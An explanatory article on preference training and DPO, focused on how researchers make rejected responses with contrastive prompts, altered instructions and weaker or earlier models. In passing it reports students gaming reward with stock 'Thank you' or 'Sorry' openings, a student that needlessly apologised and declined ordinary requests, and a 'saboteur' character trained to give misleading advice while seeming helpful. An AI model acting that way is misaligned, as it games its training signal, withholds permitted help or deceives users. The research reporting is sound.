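# Contrastive prompting and weaker models as sources of rejected responses in preference training

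## Preference pairs and how a model learns from them

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, a chosen one labeled "better" and a rejected one. For the prompt "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?", the chosen response might give three or four days and the rejected one two weeks. Training should make the model's responses more like the chosen ones and less like the rejected ones.

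Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The SFT loss is the average of −log π(y | x) over the dataset, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y after prompt x. Training lowers this loss by making the given responses more probable. SFT uses only responses worth imitating, but a preference pair also needs a bad one. Developers can easily produce it by prompting the same model to behave badly or by sampling from a smaller, older or degraded model. Experiments have given conflicting results on how well such responses work.

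### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison only says which of two responses is better, while training needs a quantity that it can raise or lower. Most methods get from one to the other through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

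P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 2 points gives a win probability of 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

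### A reward model followed by reinforcement learning

The older training method estimates rewards first and then trains the language model on them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for SFT and then ranked four to nine sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Its loss is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed label.

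In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm here was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. PPO computes the ratio of an output's probability after an update to its probability before, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1 (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

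A second restraint limits how far the model moves over the whole run. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift to responses unlike any that the reward model saw in training, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

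Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. But the procedure requires running several networks at once and sampling new responses throughout training.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, starts from the same penalised objective, whose best possible solution has a known form:

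π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the sum runs over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains of the reward, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), is the implicit reward of a response: how much more probable the model in training, the student, now makes it than the reference model does. The difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair is the margin:

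m = β log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))

The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(m) over all pairs. The student can lower it by making the chosen response more likely, by making the rejected response less likely, or by any combination that widens the margin. A common variant divides each logarithm in the margin by the number of tokens in its response to reduce the influence of length. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They attribute DPO's continued popularity to its low cost and its usefulness on tasks where no program can check the answer. The recipe for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of models, uses DPO after SFT and before a final round of reinforcement learning.

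The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of each update, makes the role of the rejected response explicit. For one pair it is

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · (∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x))

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the last bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. Both terms have the same coefficient, which contains the constant β and the weight σ(−m), which changes as the student learns. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could cause the student to degenerate.

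| Margin m | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

The student begins as an exact copy of the reference model, so every pair starts with margin 0 and weight 0.5, whatever the quality of its responses. As training proceeds, a pair's weight rises if the student orders it wrongly and falls toward 0 if the student orders it correctly by a wide margin. About 75 pairs at margin 5 have the same total weight as one pair at margin 0.

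Margins can grow quickly because they add up over tokens. With β = 0.1 and two responses of 200 tokens each, the margin reaches about 2 if the student makes every token of the chosen response about 5% more probable and every token of the rejected response about 5% less probable. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model put the chosen response ahead in 98.5% of held-out pairs after 14% of a single pass through the data. Most of the rejected responses in that run lacked the block of written-out reasoning that a good response would have, and their implicit reward fell to about −76 within the first fifth of the pass. In a companion run on a larger model, both responses in a pair were well formed and only a judge's score separated them, and the rejected ones gave a weaker negative signal.

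*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses the fading weight to argue for rejected responses that are nearly as good as the chosen ones, since a pair contributes little to further updates once a large quality gap has become a large margin. But the two responses can also be too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the other factor in the gradient, the difference between the two directions, shrinks towards zero as the student's internal representations of the two responses converge. The gradient is then close to zero even if the weight is 0.5. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that in the extreme case, chosen and rejected responses follow the same distribution and DPO has no signal to learn from.

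### On-policy and off-policy responses

DPO can train on responses from any source. Responses are on-policy if the current version of the student generates them, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere, such as other models or an existing dataset. PPO always trains on-policy. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, but many developers now alternate between sampling new responses from the student and training on them.

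Which kind works better depends on the student. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on each kind, with the same ranking model labeling all the pairs. They measured the length-corrected win rate against a fixed set of responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with on-policy pairs but only to 27.7% with off-policy pairs. Zephyr-7B rose from 8.1% to 13.7% with on-policy pairs and to 20.8% with off-policy pairs. The win rate of Phi-2, the smallest of the three, fell after training on its own responses.

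Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a student with little preference training needs variety, which its own samples lack, and later benefits more from high-quality responses close to its own. Results from a second round of training fit this explanation. After Zephyr had trained on off-policy pairs, on-policy pairs added 12.5 points, while further off-policy pairs added only 3.0. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is enough to rule out the advice that a rejected response should always come from the student.

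### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even as the student becomes less likely to write the chosen response. For example, if the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −100 to −110 while that of the rejected response falls from −100 to −150, the margin widens and the loss drops. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Their definition requires only that the chosen responses become less probable while the loss falls, but in practice both responses in the pair usually become less probable.

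The lost probability moves to other responses, which is harmless if those responses are also good. Razin and colleagues found cases where it moved to responses with the opposite meaning. When they trained small models on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never", the models often became much more likely to answer "Yes". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. In a more realistic experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer certain refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

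Their analysis traces the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. Removing the most similar pairs from the refusal data prevented the damage. Such pairs are easy to find in existing datasets. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows one in which the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler", and another in which both responses are "Female". It also finds that both chosen and rejected responses lose much of their probability after DPO.

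### Why anyone manufactures a rejected response

The usual way to obtain a pair is to sample several responses and have someone compare them. Human comparisons are expensive, and people disagree about which response is better. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues had passed a screening test and received detailed written instructions, but they agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons.

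Many developers therefore use a judge, a model that scores or compares responses after they are generated. This costs less per pair, but labeling a large dataset can still be expensive. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's annotations for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, at about $10,000. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) finds that three recent judges agree with human raters about 70% of the time and with one another about 80%. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another at a rate similar to the 70% figure, though on different data. The higher agreement among judges suggests that they share some errors, which averaging more judgments of the same kind would not remove.

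Two of these errors are well documented. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. When length varied freely, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. The researchers then held length nearly constant and showed each pair in both orders. Depending on the judge, 24% to 53% of the verdicts flipped with the order, so at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. Letting the judge declare a tie and reason criterion by criterion cut the total disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%, but a tie gives DPO no pair to train on.

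A good model often produces close comparisons of this kind when it answers the same prompt twice, and they become more common as training succeeds. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B over several rounds in which it generated both responses and judged them itself. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, as graded by an outside model, shrank to about a ninth of what it was at the start. A developer whose model produces such pairs pays for labels that are hard to get right, and the model learns little from them even when they are correct.

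Developers can avoid having a judge compare responses by producing the rejected response deliberately. They set up two generators, each a model together with its prompt, and arrange for one to be worse. The preference label is then set by construction, because it depends only on which generator wrote each response. One way to do this is with contrastive prompts, two versions of the same prompt that ask for good and for bad behaviour, as Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) did in *RLCD*. Another is to pair a stronger model with a weaker one, as Geng and colleagues did with two sizes from one model family. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for a recent open model, using models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. An invented example shows how the rejected responses from the two methods can differ. Asked how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, a capable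 model instructed to be careless might reply, "Weeks, probably. If it smells fine, eat it." A very small model with no such instruction might reply, "Cooked rice can be stored in the refrigerator for 2 weeks. It is important to store the rice in the refrigerator to keep the rice fresh." The advice is equally bad in both, but the capable model's reply is fluent and flippant, while the small model's is earnest and repetitive.

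## Rejected responses from the same model prompted to behave badly

A language model will write a worse response than usual if prompted to. In 2023, Yang and colleagues used this to build a training method called reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD). They used base models from Meta's LLaMA family, which had been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The same model wrote both responses in a pair, one under a positive prompt that encouraged the desired behaviour and one under a negative prompt that encouraged the opposite.

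### How RLCD makes and uses a pair

The method starts from a collection of conversations that break off where the assistant should speak next. Each one ends with the word "Assistant" and a colon, and the model continues from there. RLCD turns a conversation into a preference pair in three steps:

1. Write two versions of the prompt by inserting a short description in parentheses before the final colon. The positive prompt might end with "Assistant (law-abiding, ethical response):" and the negative one with "Assistant (illegal, unethical response):".
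2. Sample one response to each version from the same model.
3. Label the response to the positive prompt as chosen and the other as rejected.

Yang and colleagues then trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on the pairs, starting again from the base model. Finally, they used the preference model's scores to train the student with PPO.

For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and picked one pair at random each time. Some list several qualities, such as "helpful, honest, inoffensive" against "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic". Others name a character to imitate, such as "a very kind person" against "a really evil person". For helpfulness, they used only one pair, "giving a helpful response" and "giving an unhelpful response". In both tasks, the assistant's earlier turns received the opposite description to its last turn, which sharpened the contrast. A positive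 helpfulness prompt, for example, described the earlier turns as unhelpful and the last one as helpful.

The third task was to outline a story from a premise. For this task, the positive and negative prompts differed in the first words of the response, which the researchers wrote. One positive opening included the phrase "some interesting twists and turns", while its negative counterpart included "a very generic outline". Another negative opening described the outline as "on a slightly different topic", so that the rejected response would not follow the premise.

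### Two rules for contrastive prompts

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. The second rule is needed because any systematic difference between the two sets of responses predicts the label. If the positive prompt were a formal paragraph and the negative one a line of slang, the responses would probably differ in tone and length as well as in ethics, and the preference model could learn to reward formality.

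They advise spending more effort on the second rule than on the first, because RLCD amplified even small hints in the prompts. Early versions of the harmlessness descriptions mentioned politeness, and the student learned to raise its reward by opening most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". The researchers removed many of these mentions. In a separate experiment, the descriptions named only harmlessness and not helpfulness, and the student often avoided saying anything harmful by giving replies unrelated to the conversation. Even prompts that match perfectly in form can reward the wrong behavior if the attribute they name is too narrow.

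In one example pair, a user asks how to ruin someone's reputation and then proposes a specific, very damaging accusation. Under the positive prompt, LLaMA-7B replied, "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons", and warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences for the person's life. Under the negative prompt, it replied, "By all means, please do", and "Remember, the Internet never forgets!" The responses are similar in style but opposite in ethics, which is what the rules are meant to produce. Many other pairs were much less clear, because a 7-billion-parameter base model follows such descriptions unreliably.

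### AI feedback and context distillation

RLCD combines parts of two earlier methods, and Yang and colleagues used both as baselines. The first is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which Anthropic used in its 2022 Constitutional AI work. RLAIF samples two responses from the same prompt and asks a model which is better. In this implementation, the judge read the conversation, an instruction such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and the two responses as options A and B. The probabilities it assigned to the two letters served as the label.

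Two samples from one prompt are often similar in quality. For the reputation conversation, one RLAIF response suggested a tweet and the other suggested a vaguer accusation, so both helped the user do harm. LLaMA-7B still gave the second a 58% chance of being better, which was further from 50% than its score for most pairs. RLCD produces fewer such close pairs. This removes some difficult examples that would be informative if labeled correctly, but the labels are right more often.

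The second baseline, context distillation, uses only the positive prompt. The model writes a response with the helpful description in the prompt, and SFT then trains the student to write the same response without the description. This method has no rejected responses, so the student doesn't learn what to avoid.

### What the RLCD experiments found

Every run trained LLaMA-7B, using responses generated by either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. Each task had about 40,000 prompts. To compare two trained models, Yang and colleagues collected 200 human ratings and 1,000 GPT-4 judgments. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4 judgments that favoured the RLCD model.

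| Model that wrote the data | RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 69.7 | 89.5 | 71.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 64.5 | 74.9 | 62.2 |

RLCD beat RLAIF easily when the smaller model generated the preference data. When the larger model generated it, RLCD's lead on harmlessness shrank, the two methods were nearly even on helpfulness, and RLAIF won on outlines by 64.1% to 35.9%.

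The human raters saw smaller differences. They used an eight-point scale, where the two models' scores add up to 9 and a tie gives each 4.5. With 7B data, RLCD beat RLAIF on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38, but it only tied with context distillation (4.51 to 4.49), a comparison that GPT-4 had rated a clear win for RLCD. With 30B data, RLCD scored between 4.50 and 4.76 against RLAIF on every measure, including outlines. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only 59% of the outline comparisons, so neither the loss in the table nor the slight win among human raters is reliable.

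Longer responses may have helped RLCD in some comparisons. On helpfulness prompts, the RLCD student trained on 7B data wrote 118 tokens on average, while the RLAIF and context distillation students wrote about 35. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context distillation student answered "The light bulb" and the RLCD student wrote a long paragraph. Some of that extra length was useful, but judges tend to favour longer responses whether or not the extra text is useful. Length cannot explain all the results, because the RLCD student lost one 30B comparison to the RLAIF student despite writing longer outlines.

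Two further experiments with 7B data help identify the source of RLCD's advantage. In one, both RLAIF responses came from RLCD's positive prompt, and RLCD still won 81.2% of the harmlessness comparisons. In the other, RLAIF used binary labels instead of probabilities, and RLCD won 85.3%. The advantage therefore depends on the contrast between RLCD's two prompts and does not come from the positive prompt alone.

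Yang and colleagues also tested the preference models directly on 2,000 pairs with human labels. This table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response people preferred.

| Model that wrote the data | Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | RLCD | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA-30B | RLCD | 55.9% | 66.7% |

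On harmlessness, RLCD's 52.4% agreement is barely above chance, and it looks good mainly because RLAIF scored below chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small base model asked to pick the "less harmful" response may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. When they added worked examples to the 30B judge's prompt, its agreement rose to 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's, and GPT-4 rated the resulting student as more harmless than RLCD's by 57.9% to 42.1%. But that student had learned to answer almost everything with the same apology, saying it was not sure how to help even when a user had only mentioned taking a flight.

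Most of RLCD's lead over RLAIF came from the weakness of the judge, and the lead had already faded at 30 billion parameters. Having the judge relabel RLCD's pairs was harmful at 7B but a workable alternative at 30B. The experiments date from 2023, and current judges are far more capable than either model, so the results are poor evidence that contrastive prompts would beat a good judge today. They do show that a model too weak to tell good responses from bad ones can still generate pairs with a useful contrast.

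### DLMA: the same pairs with DPO and a self-scored margin

RLCD did not use DPO, which was only a few months old at the time. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) combined the two in a method called DLMA. They generated pairs with RLCD's descriptions, using Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT. They worried that some labels would be wrong, because sampling is random and the model sometimes misunderstands the description, so they had the model score each pair after writing it.

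The score does not require the model to answer a question about quality. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the two responses under the two prompts:

R = log(π(y_c | p₊, x) / π(y_c | p₋, x)) − log(π(y_r | p₊, x) / π(y_r | p₋, x))

Here p₊ and p₋ are the positive and negative descriptions, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, and π is the model that wrote them. The first logarithm is large if the chosen response is much more typical of the positive prompt than of the negative one. The second makes the same comparison for the rejected response, and R is the first minus the second. A refusal paired with an enthusiastic offer to help with a crime should get a high R, while two bland responses that could have come from either prompt should get an R near zero.

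Liu and colleagues justify the score by assuming that a token that makes the response more harmless is also more probable under the positive prompt. In their example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the assistant's reply begins "That is". The next word "not" leads toward a safer reply than "good" does, so it should be more likely under the positive prompt. If the assumption holds for each token, the log-ratios sum to the reward of the whole response plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's total is subtracted from the other's, as in the derivation of DPO.

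DLMA then subtracts a multiple of R from the DPO margin m, so that the loss for one pair becomes

loss = −log σ(m − β₁R)

with β₁ = 0.2 and R limited to the range from −40 to 40. Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight of 0.5 at the start of training. In DLMA the weight is σ(β₁R − m), which depends on the score from the beginning. A pair with R = 20 starts at a weight of 0.98, and its weight does not fall to 0.5 until the margin reaches 4. A pair with R = −10 starts at only 0.12. The update still favours the response labeled as chosen even when R is negative, so the score weakens a doubtful label but never reverses it.

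People who compared 1,000 of these pairs agreed with the sign of the 7B model's score, R, 79.4% of the time. When the same model was asked to say which response was better, the agreement was 56.8%, and with the 70B Llama 2 it was 66.2%. The score's higher agreement comes partly from how the pairs were made. Each response was sampled from the prompt that R associates with it, so R is positive on average whenever the two prompts produce different distributions. Its average is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between them in both directions. The sign of R therefore often repeats the label by construction. On an existing dataset of responses from other sources, the score agreed with human labels only 51.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues think those responses differ in too many other ways for the two descriptions to isolate harmlessness.

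GPT-4 preferred the DLMA student to an RLCD student of the same size on all three test sets. For the 7B models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety prompts, DLMA won 43% of comparisons and lost 25%, with the rest tied. The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time and compared the full version with each reduced one:

| Change to DLMA | Full version wins | Full version loses |
|---|---|---|
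| Both responses sampled from the same prompt | 53% | 24% |
| PPO in place of DPO | 42% | 15% |
| No self-scored margin | 30% | 17% |

The contrastive prompts contributed the most and the new score contributed the least. The RLCD baseline used PPO, so some of DLMA's lead over RLCD probably came from the change in training algorithm.

The DLMA student also did better than the original Llama 2 model given the positive prompt, winning 47% of comparisons and losing 18%. Context distillation would not be expected to produce this result, because it only trains the student to match the prompted model. Preference pairs train the student to move away from the rejected response and toward the chosen one, and the student can move further in that direction than the responses in the data.

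### A good answer to a different question

A model can also produce a rejected response when asked to answer well. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) prompted a model to write an instruction "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the user's, then answer the new instruction as well as it could. That answer became the rejected response to the original instruction. For example, if the user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, the model might change the question to ask about the freezer and correctly answer that rice keeps there for several months, which is dangerous advice for rice in the fridge. RLCD used a simpler form of the same idea when it generated outlines on a slightly different topic.

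The researchers wanted to train a judge. A version of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, wrote both responses to each of about 20,000 reasoning prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. A model then wrote up to 15 comparisons of each pair, each with its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers kept one comparison whose verdict matched the label set by how the pair was constructed, or dropped the pair if none matched. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to imitate the remaining comparisons, and the improved judge wrote the comparisons for the next round.

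Over five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same model trained on human preference labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 87.0%. The judge improved most on difficult chat questions and on safety, while its accuracy on easy chat questions fell by one point.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking directly for a bad response to the original instruction, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. After one round of training, the judge scored 80.7%, compared with 83.8% using altered instructions. A likely reason is that deliberately bad responses are often obvious enough for a judge to spot without checking them against the question, while a competent answer to the wrong question requires that check. The experiment tested only judges, and an assistant trained on the same pairs might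 not benefit in the same way.

### Prompts that improve the chosen response

Some developers still prompt for bad responses. In *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), a study of mental health support, GPT-4.1 wrote both responses to posts from Reddit. The chosen response summarised other users' advice. For the rejected one, the researchers listed 11 harmful ways to respond to someone in distress, including dismissing their feelings and offering misplaced cheerfulness. The list makes the failures more varied than a single request for an unhelpful response would. But the two prompts set quite different tasks, which breaks RLCD's second rule, and because GPT-4.1 is not the student, the failures may not be ones the student is prone to.

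Other recent work reverses the arrangement, using a special prompt to produce the chosen response and the student's answer without that prompt as the rejected one. This makes sense for a model that has already learned to be an assistant. Its normal answers are usually acceptable, but they show some habit the developer wants to change, and a prompt can produce examples of the new behaviour.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used this design to give assistants a lasting personality. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as a humorous one that is willing to tease the user gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, used the constitution to write the chosen responses in character. The student, one of three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrote the rejected responses to the same prompts without it.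 The two models differ in size, family and prompt, so DPO can teach the student to sound like GLM as well as to adopt the intended character.

The researchers added an SFT term to the DPO loss. The term rewards the student for making the chosen responses more probable in absolute terms, which works against likelihood displacement. After DPO, the student generated conversations with itself and reflections on its own character, and the researchers trained it on both in a round of SFT.

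To test how firmly the character had taken hold, Maiya and colleagues started conversations with a reply from the original, untrained model and then had the trained student continue. A classifier tried to identify the character from the student's reply. It achieved the following F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

| Student | After DPO | After DPO and self-written data |
|---|---|---|
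| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

DPO alone instilled much of the character, and the second stage made it more robust. A judge found the final models more coherent than the DPO-only versions in 75% to 88% of comparisons. The other baselines were system prompts and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. No baseline trained the student on GLM's responses alone, so the experiments do not measure how much the rejected responses contributed.

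One of the 11 characters was a saboteur that gave harmful advice while appearing helpful. For this character, the chosen responses were the bad ones, and the student's normal, helpful answers were rejected. Training still worked, since DPO teaches whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, even when the chosen ones are worse. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, whereas it stayed within about three points of the original for the two benevolent characters that the researchers tested. They attribute the drop to the instruction in the saboteur's constitution to give plausible but misleading information.

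The same design can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe two ways of making refusal pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. In both, the rejected response was the model's answer after SFT. The chosen response was a refusal, written either by a person or by the model when it was instructed in a system prompt to refuse.

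Li and colleagues trained their chat model on its own refusals rather than human-written ones. For a prompt asking how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologised, said that the model could not answer for now, and invited another question. The model's own refusal explained that viruses damage systems and that spreading them is illegal, then suggested ways to protect a computer. Li and colleagues report that training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while training on its own refusals had neither effect. They give no figures for this comparison, and the benchmark they used to evaluate the chat model had no safety category.

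Their explanation is that the human refusals were improbable under the model, so DPO had to change the model a great deal to make them likely. The example suggests another possible cause. The model's own refusal is tied to the request, while the human refusal never mentions viruses and would fit any question, so a model that learns it may start using it everywhere. Separating the two explanations would require testing human refusals that are as specific as the model's own.

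The method also depends on the model answering dangerous requests when it has no system prompt. If the model already refuses them, the pair contains two similar refusals, and Razin and colleagues found that such pairs caused the model to refuse less often.

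## Rejected responses from smaller, older or degraded models

A developer can also get a bad response without asking for one, by giving the prompt to a less capable generator. The rejected response is then that generator's normal answer, so it contains mistakes that a language model actually makes, though not necessarily the student's own. The developer needs a reason to expect one generator to do worse than the other, such as smaller size, greater age, less training or a fault in its input.

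### Smaller models

Larger models usually give better responses than smaller ones trained in the same way. Geng and colleagues relied on this to build preference pairs with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They had two models of different sizes answer the same prompt, then used the larger model's answer as the chosen response and the smaller model's as the rejected one.

In one pair, the prompt is a word problem. Dani brings two and a half dozen cupcakes for a class of 27 students, including her, plus a teacher and an aide. Three students are off sick, and everyone present gets one cupcake. The 3-billion-parameter model counts 26 people and correctly finds that 4 cupcakes remain. The 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly finds 30 cupcakes and 24 students but leaves out the two adults and answers 6. Both responses work through the problem in steps, and the main difference between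 them is that omission.

Ranking responses by model size goes back at least to 2023. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used it to train a model called ALMoST from LLaMA base models. They put example conversations in the prompts to make the base models act as assistants, so they could vary the examples as well as the size. They assumed that larger models would give better responses, and that more or better examples would help too. Five generators answered each of about 10,000 prompts, and the researchers ranked the answers in this order, from best to worst:

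1. 30 billion parameters, with three long, careful examples that the researchers wrote themselves
2. 30 billion parameters, with five standard examples
3. 13 billion parameters, with three standard examples
4. 7 billion parameters, with three standard examples
5. 7 billion parameters, with one standard example

They trained a reward model on pairs from this ranking. To check their assumptions, they had GPT-4 compare several generators with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on LLaMA.

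| Model size | Examples in the prompt | Wins in 160 comparisons with Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | One standard | 12 |
| 13B | Three standard | 17 |
| 30B | Five standard | 39 |
| 7B | Three careful | 52 |
| 30B | Three careful | 77 |

Size helped, but the quality of the examples mattered more. The 7B model with careful examples won more often than the 30B model with standard ones, so a developer who ranks generators by size should check that the smaller model doesn't have the better prompt.

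Even if the ranking is right on average, individual pairs can be wrong, because a strong model sometimes fails and a weak one sometimes does well. Kim and colleagues therefore removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know", and kept a pair only if the chosen response was longer than the rejected one or not much shorter than average. They also trained a second reward model on answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and dropped any pair that this model scored in the opposite order.

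About 13,000 pairs remained. The final reward model agreed with human preferences 65.2% of the time on a separate dataset. Without the filter for phrases and length, agreement fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% from always picking the longer response.

### Older models

Developers can also pair a recent model with an older or less advanced one. Intel's 2023 orca_dpo_pairs dataset used responses from GPT-4 as chosen and responses from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as rejected. As with the in-character responses from GLM, DPO on such pairs can also teach the student the style of the model that wrote the chosen responses.

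UltraFeedback, another dataset from 2023, collected responses from a wider range of models. GPT-4 scored the responses, and the chosen response was picked by score, so a weak model's response could be chosen over a stronger model's. Hugging Face used pairs from this dataset to train the chat model Zephyr.

By 2025, most of the models in UltraFeedback were out of date, which let Geng and colleagues build a dataset of responses that were all weaker than the student's. They filtered the models by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from anonymous models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the smaller of their two students, was rated 1103, so they removed every response from a model rated above 1100. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, rated 1091. In the filtered dataset, a pair could have a chosen response from Vicuna and a rejected one from Pythia-12B, an even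 older model.

DPO on these pairs raised the 3B student's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0 and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student's from 63.9 to 64.5. SFT on the chosen responses made both students worse. GPT-4's scores still determined the labels, so this experiment tested the use of weak responses but not labeling by construction.

Size also predicts ratings poorly across model generations. Llama-2-70B-Chat stayed in the dataset because its rating was below 1100, although it is more than 20 times larger than the 3B student.

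### Earlier checkpoints of the student

A student that improves during training leaves weaker versions of itself behind. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used these versions to write rejected responses. Their method, SPIN, needs only the kind of data that SFT uses, a set of prompts with good responses. Each round has three steps:

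1. The current student answers prompts from the dataset.
2. The dataset's response to each prompt becomes the chosen one, and the student's becomes the rejected one.
3. The student trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. The version that wrote the latest rejected responses serves as the reference model.

The new student then generates the rejected responses for the next round. In one example, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's response includes a warning about missing current data and describes buses as historically the most popular choice. The student's response gives exact shares, including 55% for cars and 12% for bikes, which are probably made up. After one round of training, the student's response also begins with a warning about missing data and describes the transport options without percentages.

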